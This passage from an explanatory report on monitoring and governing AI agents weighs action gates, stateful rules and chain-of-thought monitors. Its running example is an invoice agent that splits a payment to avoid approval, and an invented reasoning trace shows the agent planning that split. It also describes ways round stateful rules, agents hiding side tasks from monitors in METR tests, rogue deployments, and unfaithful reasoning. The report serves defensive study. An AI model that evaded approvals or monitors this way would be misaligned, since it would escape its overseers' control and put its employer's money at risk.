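Critics can answer that a platform fed by other systems can analyze only the data those systems send. For example, if an agent built with LangGraph, a widely used framework, runs outside watsonx Orchestrate, a developer has to add IBM's tracing code to it before its traces can appear in IBM's dashboard, according to IBM's *Exporting observability traces with Observability SDK*. Without that code, the dashboard will show nothing about the agent's runs, however good its analysis is.

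Partial traces can be just as unhelpful. If the invoice agent's trace contains the name of the payment tool but not the amounts or the invoice number, the platform will show two successful payments with nothing to link them. Even a complete trace may reach the platform only after the payment has gone through.

This objection applies to specialised monitors too, since they also need a developer to connect them to each agent. But a horizontal platform's inventory can reveal which agents haven't been connected. OneTrust searches customers' accounts with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for AI systems, and ServiceNow advertises 30 new integrations for finding them. Suppose the search finds 40 agents and the platform receives traces from 31. The company then knows that nine agents are running unmonitored, which it couldn't learn from a monitor without an inventory.

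The search may miss agents such as OpenClaw that employees run on their own hardware. Finding an agent also doesn't connect it to anything, so the manufacturer would still have to put a check with a stateful rule in front of the payment tool to stop the split payment.

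## The case for checking actions instead of reasoning

The manufacturer loses €9,200 only when the bank executes a payment, not when the agent reasons about making one. Supporters of action checks therefore want to enforce rules at the point where an action takes effect. A check on the payment call works just as well if the agent's chain of thought is misleading or missing, and a company can use the same check for agents built on different providers' models.

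The drawback of checking actions is that someone has to write each rule in advance, in terms of facts the checking software can observe. The software also has to store enough history to detect when several permitted actions add up to a forbidden one.

### Controls between an agent and its tools

A gateway is a natural place for such a check because the agent's requests already pass through it. The network software company F5 sells one that keeps a registry of tool servers and lets customers allow or deny each tool separately, according to SC Media's *One gateway to govern them all*. Customers can also set a quota for each tool. The manufacturer could let the invoice agent use the payment tool but not the tool that changes suppliers' bank details.

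Allowing or blocking a whole tool doesn't limit how much the agent pays. Setting that limit requires software that reads the call's arguments. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* (2026) describes a product that can limit refunds and restrict who receives an email. Arcjet returns a decision before the action executes, and the customer's application then stops the action, asks a person or explains the refusal to the agent. The protection depends on the application obeying the decision. Arcjet also links an agent's actions across sessions, which a rule about sequences of actions would need. These are the vendors' descriptions of their own products, and neither article reports a test.

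Other limits are tied to the agent's identity. Okta, which sells identity management software, has a gateway that monitors agents' actions inline and decides in real time whether to authorise them, as Anthony (2026) reports in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US advised organisations to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. The invoice agent, for example, could be allowed to read invoices and pay existing suppliers, but only during a run.

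Giving each agent its own identity also helps investigators, who can't tell from a shared account's log which agent made a payment. But limiting what each identity can do doesn't prevent the split payment, which requires no extra permissions.

A process model gives the company more control over the order of events. A person specifies the permitted sequence in advance, such as matching the invoice to an order, obtaining approval if the amount exceeds €10,000, and then paying. The agent might read the invoice and resolve discrepancies, but the software that runs the process decides when the payment step becomes available. Forrester notes that approval gates, timers and escalations then belong to the process model and not to the agent's reasoning. The agent therefore can't decide to skip them. This works well for invoices, which follow much the same route every time, but less well for investigating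 computer failures, where nobody can list all the useful steps beforehand.

### Agents that only propose

A stricter design prevents the agent from executing any action with lasting effects itself. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* describes an agent that can gather information but has no credentials for changing outside systems. To change anything, it must submit a structured proposal. Separate software checks the proposal against a contract, a file of limits that the agent can't modify, and executes the action only if the proposal complies.

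The article gives the example of an AI insurance agent that may quote for properties worth up to £10 million. If the agent proposes a quote for a £15 million property, the software blocks it and refers the case to a senior underwriter, who never has to look at the routine £2 million submissions. This is meant to stop reviewers from clicking "approve" without reading, as people begin to do when they receive dozens of requests.

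Approvals can arrive late, so if the underwriter overrides the refusal, the software checks the current situation again before acting. It rejects the override if conditions have changed too much since the agent made its proposal. The design delays every consequential action, and someone has to write and maintain the contracts. According to the article, it is excessive for low-risk assistants.

The weak point of this approach is that the proposal consists of the agent's own claims. If the agent reads £15 million in the documents but enters £9 million, the proposal still complies with the contract. The software needs its own source for the value to detect the discrepancy.

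The article's protection against changed goals has a similar weakness. Like the fingerprint check that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, it can reveal that someone has edited the agent's mission, but not that the agent has stopped pursuing it. An agent that had abandoned its mission could still submit the correct fingerprint with each proposal.

Some research systems rely less on what the agent enters. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for authorising agents' actions. In its example, an agent may email a report to Alice once. The agent refers to the stored result of a directory lookup instead of typing Alice's address, and the software accepts an address only from that lookup. *LedgerAgent* (2026) records what the agent's tools have returned and checks each call that would change something against this record immediately before the call runs. An insurer could use either method to take the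 property's value from the submission instead of the agent's proposal.

Experiments provide good evidence that such gates enforce the rules they contain. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and tests it on a banking agent under prompt injection. In 183 of 432 combinations of task and attack, the agent attempted a call with the attacker's account or credential, and the gate refused it every time.

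The same gate lets through a payment that the attacker diverts to someone already in the customer's transaction history, because the policy treats known payees as legitimate. The invoice agent's split payment would raise the same problem, since both halves go to a real supplier.

A gate also doesn't have to make an agent less useful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested one on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks, with 1,968 trials for each model. The rules covered matters such as bookings, cancellations and refunds. Where agents broke a rule, enforcement improved compliance without reducing their success at the task. An agent whose action is refused can often try a permitted action instead.

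### A stateful rule for the split payment

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a general definition of a policy that covers most of these controls. A policy is a function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the steps so far.

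In Forrester's version of the split payment, five transfers of $1,000 get around a $1,000 cap. A stateful rule can keep a running total for each invoice number. If T is the total already paid against the invoice and a is the amount of the new transfer, the rule allows the transfer only if

T + a ≤ $1,000

The software adds a to T after an allowed transfer and leaves T unchanged after a refusal. The result depends only on whether the invoice number also stays the same.

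| Transfer of $1,000 | Same invoice number each time | New invoice number each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total $1,000: allow | Total $1,000: allow |
| 2 | Total would be $2,000: refuse | Total $1,000: allow |
| 3 | Total would be $2,000: refuse | Total $1,000: allow |
| 4 | Total would be $2,000: refuse | Total $1,000: allow |
| 5 | Total would be $2,000: refuse | Total $1,000: allow |
| Money paid | $1,000 | $5,000 |

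Even if the invoice number stays the same, the rule lets the first $1,000 through, because at that point the transfer looks identical to the payment of a small invoice. The company could prevent this by having the software look up the invoice's full amount and require approval for any payment towards an invoice above $1,000.

An agent can defeat the rule without intending to deceive anyone, for example by adding "-1" and "-2" to the invoice number to keep the transfers apart in the accounts. The best remedy is to take the number from the accounting system, much as *Agenra* takes Alice's address from the directory, so that a made-up number doesn't match any invoice.

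Another remedy is to add up payments without using the invoice number. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, combines a cap on each transaction with rolling daily, weekly and monthly budgets. Five transfers on the same day would count towards the same daily budget whatever references they carried. But the budget must cover all the agent's legitimate payments, so an agent that normally pays $50,000 a day could still split a $5,000 invoice unnoticed.

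*AESP* also shows that combining rules can weaken them. When an agent has several policies, the system approves an action if any one of them permits it. Adding a strict policy for one supplier therefore doesn't restrict the agent if a broader policy still covers that supplier.

Checks can also fail when actions happen at the same time. Suppose the agent sends two $600 transfers for the same invoice at the same moment. Both checks read a total of $0, both allow the transfer, and $1,200 leaves the account. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this "stale authorization" because another operation has changed the total between the check and the payment. The usual solution is to reserve the money before paying. *AESP* counts outstanding reservations towards its budgets, and *Agenra* deducts from the agent's quota before the tool call.

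Stateful rules can do more than add up amounts. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a hospital agent that may open records only for patients assigned to the requesting clinician. A similar rule for the support agent that compiles 200 customer records could have the software allow each lookup only if the customer had an open support request. Nobody would have to decide how many lookups were too many, but the agent could still compile the records of 200 customers if they all had open requests.

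### MI9's events, scores and rules

Wang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in MI9, which they published in August 2025. A company adds it to the agents it already runs. For each type of agent software, an adapter translates the agent's activity into events of three types:

- Cognitive events record changes in plans, goals and memory, such as the start of a plan or the setting of a goal.
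- Action events record dealings with the outside world, such as tool calls and requests for authorisation.
- Coordination events record messages between agents, the creation of subagents and referrals to people.

The cognitive events make MI9 a hybrid of action and reasoning monitoring. Some of its rules rely on a signal that the agent has set a new goal, though none interpret the text of the chain of thought. Not all agent software provides this signal. Wang and colleagues say that OpenAI's kit mainly exposes actions, while frameworks such as LangChain can expose more. MI9 requires only action events, so it can also work as a pure action monitor, with less information.

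To decide how closely to watch an agent, MI9 calculates an Agency-Risk Index. It covers autonomy (how independently the agent carries out tasks), adaptability (how far it changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how much it retains between sessions). Each has four criteria scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 12. The index is the average of the three fractions:

ARI = (autonomy / 12 + adaptability / 12 + continuity / 12) / 3

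An agent whose totals are 9, 4 and 6 has a score of (0.75 + 0.33 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.53. The four tiers end at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, so this agent belongs in the third. Agents in higher tiers are monitored more often.

The index measures what an agent is capable of, not how much damage it could do. An agent with the maximum score for autonomy and zero for the other two measures would score 0.33 overall and fall in the second tier, even if it could make unlimited payments. MI9 factors in the money at stake only later, when determining how to respond to a violation.

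MI9 also rechecks an agent's permissions during a run. In one example, when a retail banking agent starts to configure computer systems, MI9 revokes its administrator rights and leaves it with read-only access. A subagent receives permissions only through a recorded chain of delegation, so an agent can't escape a limit by creating a subagent.

MI9 uses finite-state machines for rules about sequences. A finite-state machine records which stage a process has reached and moves to another stage when a specified event arrives. In the approval example, a call to the bank transfer tool moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the sequence. Otherwise it reports a violation.

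The alarm therefore comes a minute after the agent requests the transfer. If the bank has already executed it, the rule only records the loss. To prevent the loss, the software has to hold the transfer until the approval arrives and cancel it if the time runs out. In another example, Wang and colleagues have MI9 block a trade until a person authorises it. The rule and the hold have to be built separately, so a company that installs only the rule gets an alarm but no way to stop the transfer.

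The machines also have limited memory. A machine that records only stages can't keep a running total of payments, so catching the split invoice requires a separate counter. A typical pattern has fewer than ten events. Each agent also has its own machines, so five agents that contact the same customer would each pass their own machine's checks. Wang and colleagues say that MI9 can respond to violations that involve several agents, but this requires a rule that combines the agents' events.

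### Drift and graduated containment

Some harmful changes don't match any predefined sequence. To detect these, MI9 compares an agent's recent behaviour with its usual behaviour for the same goal. It keeps a separate baseline for each goal because an agent preparing an audit should use its tools differently from one paying invoices.

MI9 measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a baseline P, recent behaviour Q and their average M, the formula is

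JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

Here p, q and m are the shares of each tool in P, Q and M. The result ranges from 0 bits, when the two patterns are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no tools in common.

Suppose 80% of the invoice agent's calls are normally database lookups, 15% are messages and 5% are payments. Recently the shares have been 50%, 20% and 30%. The averages are 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%. The first sum comes to 0.116 and the second to 0.083, so the divergence is about 0.10 bits.

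Payments have risen to six times their usual share, but the drift score is only a tenth of the maximum. A company would need a fairly low threshold to notice the change, and MI9 sets its thresholds based on how much the agent's behaviour has varied in the past. Splitting one invoice would barely change the score, because an extra payment among 200 calls changes the payment share by about half a percentage point. MI9 therefore treats drift as a reason to watch the agent more closely, not as a violation in itself.

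When MI9 intervenes, it has four levels of containment. The mildest keeps the agent running but collects more information and requires human checks on high-risk decisions. The second lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans and goals until someone has reviewed them. The third takes away certain tools or replaces them with read-only versions. The strongest moves the agent into a simulated environment, where its calls return realistic answers but have no real effect.

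Wang and colleagues prefer these steps to an immediate shutdown because a trading agent that stops halfway may leave its employer with an unprotected position. The choice of level matters as much as the detection. If MI9 detected the split invoice after the first payment and only blocked new plans, the agent could still make the second payment as part of its current task. Removing the payment tool would prevent the second payment.

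### What MI9's test measured

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, of which 362 contained no attack. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations. OpenTelemetry with a policy engine detected 93.98%, and LangSmith, a product for tracing AI applications, detected 68.52% with the same engine.

The scenarios and logs came from Google's Gemini models, not from real agents, and a Gemini model also judged the results. The baselines didn't receive the cognitive events. Wang and colleagues believe that most violations originate in these events, so a system that receives them should detect more by design. The comparison suggests that the events are useful if an agent reports them accurately, but it doesn't measure how often a real agent would do so.

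The scenarios also match the problem poorly. They include 149 prompt injections, 148 attempts to extract information from a model and 111 cases of poisoned data, but Wang and colleagues list no category for split transactions or similar sequences. They also included the poisoned data cases even though they place harms from training data outside MI9's scope.

A system that enforces rules at the point of action should be judged mainly on the share of violations it prevents. MI9 blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete, a result that gets less prominence. The baselines blocked far fewer, 11.6% and 2.0%, but MI9 still detected many violations that it didn't prevent.

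### Five transfers that look normal

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, explain more clearly why a monitor needs both drift detection and sequence rules. Their system, RiskGate, allows an action only if

S ≥ B + ε

S estimates how well the agent's observed behaviour fits its normal pattern, and ε is a safety margin. B estimates the risk that checking one action can't reveal. It has three parts: drift, unequal treatment of different groups and dangerous sequences of actions. Marín and Chaudhary present this as a design principle, not a proven law.

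In the main example, someone makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within half an hour. Transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval. The drift detector compares the shares of balance checks, transfers and account changes. After four transfers, it has measured a difference of about 0.002 bits, well below the alarm threshold of 0.085. The detector doesn't use amounts or destinations, so it can't recognise what makes these transfers suspicious.

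A sequence rule catches them by detecting three or more transfers to the same destination that are each below the approval threshold but together reach it. Marín and Chaudhary have the rule block the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. By their definition, though, it should block the third, which would limit the loss to $9,600. A $5,000 limit on the running total would block the second and limit the loss to $4,800, but it would also block a second legitimate payment to a regular supplier.

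The rule uses the destination, so a new invoice number doesn't defeat it, but using five different bank accounts would. Each stateful rule relies on something that stays constant across the steps, and an agent or attacker that can change it can get around the rule.

RiskGate also condenses an agent's condition into a single score and predicts when it will reach zero, which can hide a problem in one area. In a second example, a credit agent gradually begins to reject more applicants from a minority group. Good scores for drift and stability raise the average, so RiskGate predicts that the agent has about 1,200 operations left, although it will break the fairness limit after about 180. RiskGate also tracks the fairness measure separately, and in the example that measure triggers the intervention.

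Unlike MI9, RiskGate has no measured detection rates. Marín and Chaudhary instead compared its design with eleven failures that other researchers had documented in live agents. They rated its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one, which involved agents working together. Their example is a sound argument that drift detection can't replace sequence rules, but its arithmetic uses assumed numbers.

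### When every action is permitted

The main objection to action checks comes from the two Forrester tests that adding up actions can't solve. When the agent asks a manager to approve a supplier without mentioning the lawsuit, a gateway detects only a message to the right person through an approved tool. When the agent recommends a cloud provider that isn't the cheapest, it makes no payment and changes no records. The harm occurs when a person acts on the advice, and no gate controls that decision.

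Supporters of action checks can partly answer this by relying less on what the agent tells people. The company's software could attach court and audit records to every supplier request, even if the agent didn't mention them. In the design where agents only propose actions, the reviewer can also see the information the agent worked from, including anything it left out of its request.

When an agent recommends a cloud provider, the software could compare the prices of all compliant providers and reject any recommendation that wasn't the cheapest. That works because price is easy to measure and someone has turned the user's request into a rule. *Agenra* acknowledges this limit: "Enforcement cannot infer such requirements from intent." In *LedgerAgent*, too, people write the rules for each domain as code. If a user asks for "a sensible provider", the software may have no rule precise enough to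 enforce.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues propose a separate module that determines which types of action are permissible, and a guard that enforces its decisions. In their example, an AI therapist might have to assess a patient's risk of self-harm, but the guard sees only concrete operations, such as producing the next words or dialling a number. The guard has to determine which type of action these operations amount to, which they say can be far from trivial. They leave an empirical evaluation of the design to future work.

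Monitoring software can judge a payment mostly from the tool's name and arguments. To judge a message to a procurement manager, it has to work out what the message implies and omits. That requires interpreting the agent's words, which action checks were supposed to make unnecessary.

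## The case for reading the agent's plans and reasoning

Suppose the invoice agent pays one supplier €9,200 twice in an afternoon, under two invoice numbers. In one run, the supplier made two deliveries and charged for each. In another, the agent split a single €18,400 invoice and added a suffix to its number. The tool calls look alike, so a check based only on them has to allow both runs or block both. Reading the chain of thought may reveal the difference, because the agent might mention two deliveries in the first run and, in the second, that smaller payments don't need approval.

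Supporters also hope that reading the reasoning will give an earlier warning. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe the method as monitoring the steps a model writes and intervening if they express a concerning intention. In the split invoice example, that could mean stopping even the first payment.

Reading the reasoning could also help with the agent that recommends a supplier without mentioning a lawsuit. If the agent writes that the lawsuit would delay approval and omits it for that reason, a monitor can flag the omission without needing a rule about lawsuits. If the agent considers the lawsuit unimportant, its reasoning may contain nothing suspicious, and the manager still won't know about the lawsuit.

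### Why an agent might write down its intention

The general argument comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. Reasoning models write at length before they answer or act, and the paper notes that their training mostly rewards the final result, not the reasoning. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to break a rule.

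They also argue that models have to write out their reasoning for some tasks. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only as part of the text the model writes. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which works as the model's memory.

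For easier tasks, models don't need to write out their reasoning but often do anyway. Korbak and colleagues give the example of an agent that falls for a prompt injection and writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor could act on that sentence even if the recipient and the amount looked normal. But this is only a tendency, and further training could remove it.

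Dividing €18,400 by two takes very little reasoning, so the invoice agent could split the payment without writing down why. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise considers monitoring most effective against harms that require complex reasoning and expects it to miss harms that don't (*Issue Brief*, 2026). The argument from necessity is therefore stronger for an elaborate cyberattack than for the small policy breaches that a manufacturer is more likely to encounter.

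### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

The software that runs the agent first has to capture the agent's chain of thought, messages, tool calls and tool results. It then passes this record, the agent's task and the policy to check against to the monitor, which is usually another language model.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes the instructions for such a monitor. The monitor must decide whether the agent is pursuing a different task from the one it received, and the instructions list examples such as disguising unrelated actions or writing hidden access into code. The monitor must not flag behaviour that the assigned task requires, even if it involves hacking. The instructions appear both before and after the record of the run.

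The monitor writes a short review and ends with a score from 0 to 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the agent was pursuing another task. For the invoice agent, the manufacturer would instead ask how likely it is that the agent is getting around a payment rule. The following chain of thought is invented:

> Invoice 4471 is for €18,400 and is due today. Anything above €10,000 needs approval, and the head of finance is away until Monday. If I send two payments of €9,200, neither will need approval and the supplier will be paid on time. I'll send the first one now.

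The monitor might return this verdict:

Suppose a policy requires a person to approve any payment above €10,000. An agent knows that invoice 4471 needs approval and plans to split it into two payments so that "neither will need approval". Its next step is a payment of €9,200. The monitor gives the case a score of 0.94 and marks the payment to be held for review.

A score triggers an alarm only if it reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. METR applies the monitor to innocent runs, in which the agent has only its normal task, and sets the threshold so that 5% of them trigger an alarm. The manufacturer could do the same with 200 past runs that its staff have checked. If ten of them score 0.30 or more, a threshold of 0.30 gives a false-alarm rate of 10/200, or 5%.

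The right threshold depends on both the monitor and the agent. For one pairing in METR's test, it was only 0.12, so a run that scored 0.15 would have triggered an alarm. A company that copied a threshold of 0.5 from another system could miss most of what its own monitor would flag at the right threshold.

Even a 5% false-positive rate can make most alarms false when violations are rare. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 runs a week, two of them harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of harmful runs. On average it will flag 1.6 harmful runs and about 50 harmless ones each week, so only about 3% of its alarms will be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the workload but let more harmful runs through.

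After an alert, the software can block the step, replace it with a safer one or send the run for closer review, as Korbak and colleagues suggest. For the split invoice, it could hold the payment and show the head of finance the agent's explanation, which would be far more informative than a request to approve a €9,200 payment to a known supplier.

False alarms also matter less if the model can easily retry the step. For example, the software could discard a proposed payment and have the agent try again before any money moves. But if the software repeats this until an attempt passes, it may accept one that passes only because it reveals less about the agent's intention.

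METR's monitors read complete runs. To prevent the first payment, the manufacturer would have to run its monitor inline, where it would have less evidence than METR's monitors because it couldn't see what the agent did next.

### Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

A company can also ask the agent to commit to a plan, then check that plan before the agent takes its first step. This doesn't require access to the chain of thought, because the agent submits the plan as ordinary output. Forrester describes software that puts the plan into a standard form and compares either the whole plan or its high-risk steps with the company's policy.

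The invoice agent's plan might look like this in standard form:

| Step | Tool | Recipient | Amount | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice lookup | Accounting database | None | 4471 |
| 2 | Message | Supplier-records agent | None | 4471 |
| 3 | Payment | Supplier | €9,200 | 4471 |
| 4 | Payment | Supplier | €9,200 | 4471 |

The software can read steps 3 and 4 together and find that the agent plans to pay €18,400 without approval. It can block the plan, send it to a person, or narrow it, for example by letting the agent look up the invoice and confirm the account but not pay. In each case, the supplier receives nothing until the problem is resolved.

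The conversion is harder than it looks in the table. An agent might write "settle the invoice in two parts" one day and "pay half now and the rest afterwards" another, and the software has to turn both into the same two rows. The plan "pay the supplier" could mean one payment or several. The software could reject vague plans, but the agent may not have the amount until it looks up the invoice.

Plan review is even less effective when the agent changes its plan midway. Suppose the agent plans to request approval and make a single payment of €18,400, and this plan passes the policy check. The agent then learns that the head of finance is away and decides to split the payment. The software never reviewed this new plan, and the earlier check offers no protection unless the software compares every tool call with the approved plan and sends any departure back for review.

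Comparing an agent's actions with its plan is easy if the agent rarely departs from the plan. But an agent that investigates computer failures may depart from its plan after almost every result, because it uses each result to decide where to look next. A strict comparison would then stop it constantly, and a loose one would let it take steps nobody had approved.

An agent can also change its priorities without changing its plan. The agent asked for the cheapest cloud provider could recommend a more expensive one and still follow its plan to compare the compliant providers and recommend one.

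Despite these problems, Forrester thinks plan review has the clearest path to becoming a common standard. Companies could give a higher trust rating to agents that show their plans and restrict those that don't, which would encourage developers to build agents that show them. A horizontal governance platform could record the rating in its inventory, but it would still need software at the point where the agent starts work.

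### Tests with and without the reasoning

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Korbak and colleagues cite it to support the claim that monitors can catch misbehaviour more effectively when they read reasoning than when they read only actions. The models in that work are now old, but METR made the same comparison in a more recent test.

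METR gave each agent an ordinary main task and a side task to complete without alerting an observer. The six main tasks included finding election results on Wikipedia and extracting a secret from a small language model. The nine side tasks ranged from counting odd numbers to installing software with a known security flaw. METR showed the monitor the main task and the record of the run, but not the instruction to do the side task.

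Monitors caught an average of 80% of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task when its reasoning was visible to them, compared with 52% when it wasn't. METR originally reported a gap of more than 50 percentage points, but corrected the figures in July 2026. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning, so the two averages may not cover the same monitors.

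For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. The gain may be smaller because METR had summaries of this model's reasoning instead of the full text, or because the monitors already caught most of these runs from the actions alone. METR cautions against comparing the two models directly, because it had to exclude different runs for each.

One run shows how similar innocent and harmful actions can look. OpenAI's o3-pro had to extract a secret from the small model while following a hidden instruction to copy a nonsense phrase into a file. It tried the phrase as a password, then wrote it in the file under "Candidate passphrases". Every monitor gave the run a low score, and some described the agent's actions as reasonable debugging. The entry was suspicious only because of the hidden instruction, so the agent's reasoning would have exposed it if it had mentioned that instruction.

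The strongest monitors also tended to miss side tasks that agents could do mostly in their reasoning. If an agent solves a hidden puzzle and writes one number in its notes, a monitor that can't see the reasoning has almost nothing to judge. The invoice agent's decision to omit a lawsuit likewise leaves no action for a monitor to see.

Giving a monitor more text doesn't guarantee a good verdict. When GPT-4o acted as a monitor, it detected that an agent had run a tool for finding security weaknesses, but classed this as something that might be part of extracting the secret. Long reasoning can also make a run too long for a monitor to process. METR gave such runs a score of 0, which in practice would let the longest runs pass unchecked.

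The test is small, and METR calls it early-stage. The 5% threshold depends on about six of the 120 innocent runs, so one unusual run can shift it noticeably. METR also made no special effort to get the agents to conceal their reasoning, and few agents used sophisticated methods to hide the side task. The results are good evidence that reading the reasoning helps a monitor catch a careless agent, but weaker evidence about an agent that plans to evade the monitor.

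In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model rate chains of thought for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. Coverage matters more for the invoice agent, because a readable chain of thought is of little use if it leaves out the reason for the second payment.

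Emmons and colleagues measured how models reason by default and recommend separate tests with models that deliberately try to evade monitoring. Readable reasoning can also be wrong when a model isn't trying to deceive. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained on synthetic maths problems gave invalid reasoning for 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems.

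### What developers do with their own agents

AI companies already use models to monitor agents during training, testing and deployment, according to METR. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring internal agents that write code and act on its systems. These companies have an advantage over the manufacturer because they control both the model and the systems where its agents work.

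METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the best outside view of this practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the companies monitored internal use. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust.

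That conclusion is evidence that internal monitoring is not enough, even at companies that can read everything their models write. Outsiders can't tell from it how often each company's monitors catch a harmful run. The companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them.

Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that red-teamers, who try to get past the defences, have also found activity that developers' monitors didn't cover. A governance platform's inventory could help find such gaps.

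The practice also has some support outside the companies. Srikumar and Nguyen write that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls for monitoring agents' chains of thought for signs of unsafe plans before the agents act. "Calls for" may be too strong, since the report describes itself as "not prescriptive about what should be done". The report concludes that current risk management techniques in general are improving but insufficient.

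The Frontier Model Forum also treats reasoning monitors as one layer of defence among several. Under this approach, the manufacturer would keep the running total on each invoice even if it bought a very good reasoning monitor. The monitor might detect an agent inventing invoice numbers to get around the total.

### Whether the advantage is lasting

The useful figure for a buyer is the uplift, the difference between what a monitor catches with the reasoning and what it catches from actions alone:

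uplift = catch rate with reasoning and actions − catch rate with actions only

For GPT-5 in METR's test, the uplift was 80% − 52%, or 28 percentage points. It could fall to five points because the reasoning became less informative and the first rate dropped to 57%, in which case the monitor would miss far more than before. It could also fall to five because monitors became better at judging actions and the second rate rose to 75%, in which case the company would have less need for the reasoning. The two catch rates therefore need to appear alongside the difference.

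The three leading developers now publish some version of a comparison between monitors that can read an agent's reasoning and monitors that can't. OpenAI has included one in the reports that accompany its models since GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its reporting on how well monitors detect misbehaviour builds on *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues, published in December 2025. Anthropic makes the comparison on SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by agents. Google DeepMind reports results for monitors that read only actions, only reasoning, or both. Davies and Bearman warn that buyers can't use these figures to rank the developers' models, because each developer uses different tasks, conditions and measures.

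They identify five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect what the model computed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the reasoning must help it do so. If any condition fails, the rest can be useless. For example, a superb monitor won't help the manufacturer if the invoice agent reaches its decision without writing anything about it.

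The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to protect these conditions by publishing standard tests of monitorability and by generally not training chains of thought to "look nice". It also asks them to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, at least until other methods offer similar insight into a model. It allows exceptions where another safety benefit outweighs the loss of monitorability.

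The latest models have already become harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but still considered its reasoning legible and informative.

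METR's 80% catch rate may therefore be too high for an agent built on one of these models. If the manufacturer's provider replaced the model inside the invoice agent, the monitor could catch fewer split payments even with the same instructions and threshold. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test with and without the reasoning after each model change.

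## Does the written reasoning show what drives the action?

The invoice agent's chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if it has some connection to the payment, but the connection doesn't have to be complete. Suppose the agent splits the payment because the head of finance is away, the supplier has complained about late payments, and training has left the model strongly inclined to finish its tasks. The agent writes only, "Two payments of €9,200 don't need approval, so the supplier gets its money today." This omits most of what led to the decision, so it isn't fully faithful, but it is still monitorable because a monitor can predict from it that the agent is about to get around the approval rule.

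If the agent instead writes "The supplier prefers instalments" when the supplier has said no such thing, the text is unfaithful and conceals the breach. An empty chain of thought contains nothing false, but it gives a monitor nothing to check. *Monitoring Monitorability* notes that a chain of thought doesn't represent a model's full computation, so a company that insisted on complete faithfulness would have to reject every model. But a monitor needs only the reasoning relevant to its policy.

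Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, such as a hint, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. A model may also need to write text to compute, even though the words don't describe the computation. To detect this, researchers alter the text and check whether performance drops as expected. Finally, the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see, in which case rewording the text should make the model perform worse.

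OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example of a plausible but misleading justification. In a test called "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", OpenAI introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the chain of thought appeared to be independent of the change. The influence would have been hard for a monitor to detect.

### When a task forces a model to write

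Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks leave evidence in the chain of thought because a Transformer can perform only a limited number of consecutive operations before it writes the next token. If a task requires more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results.

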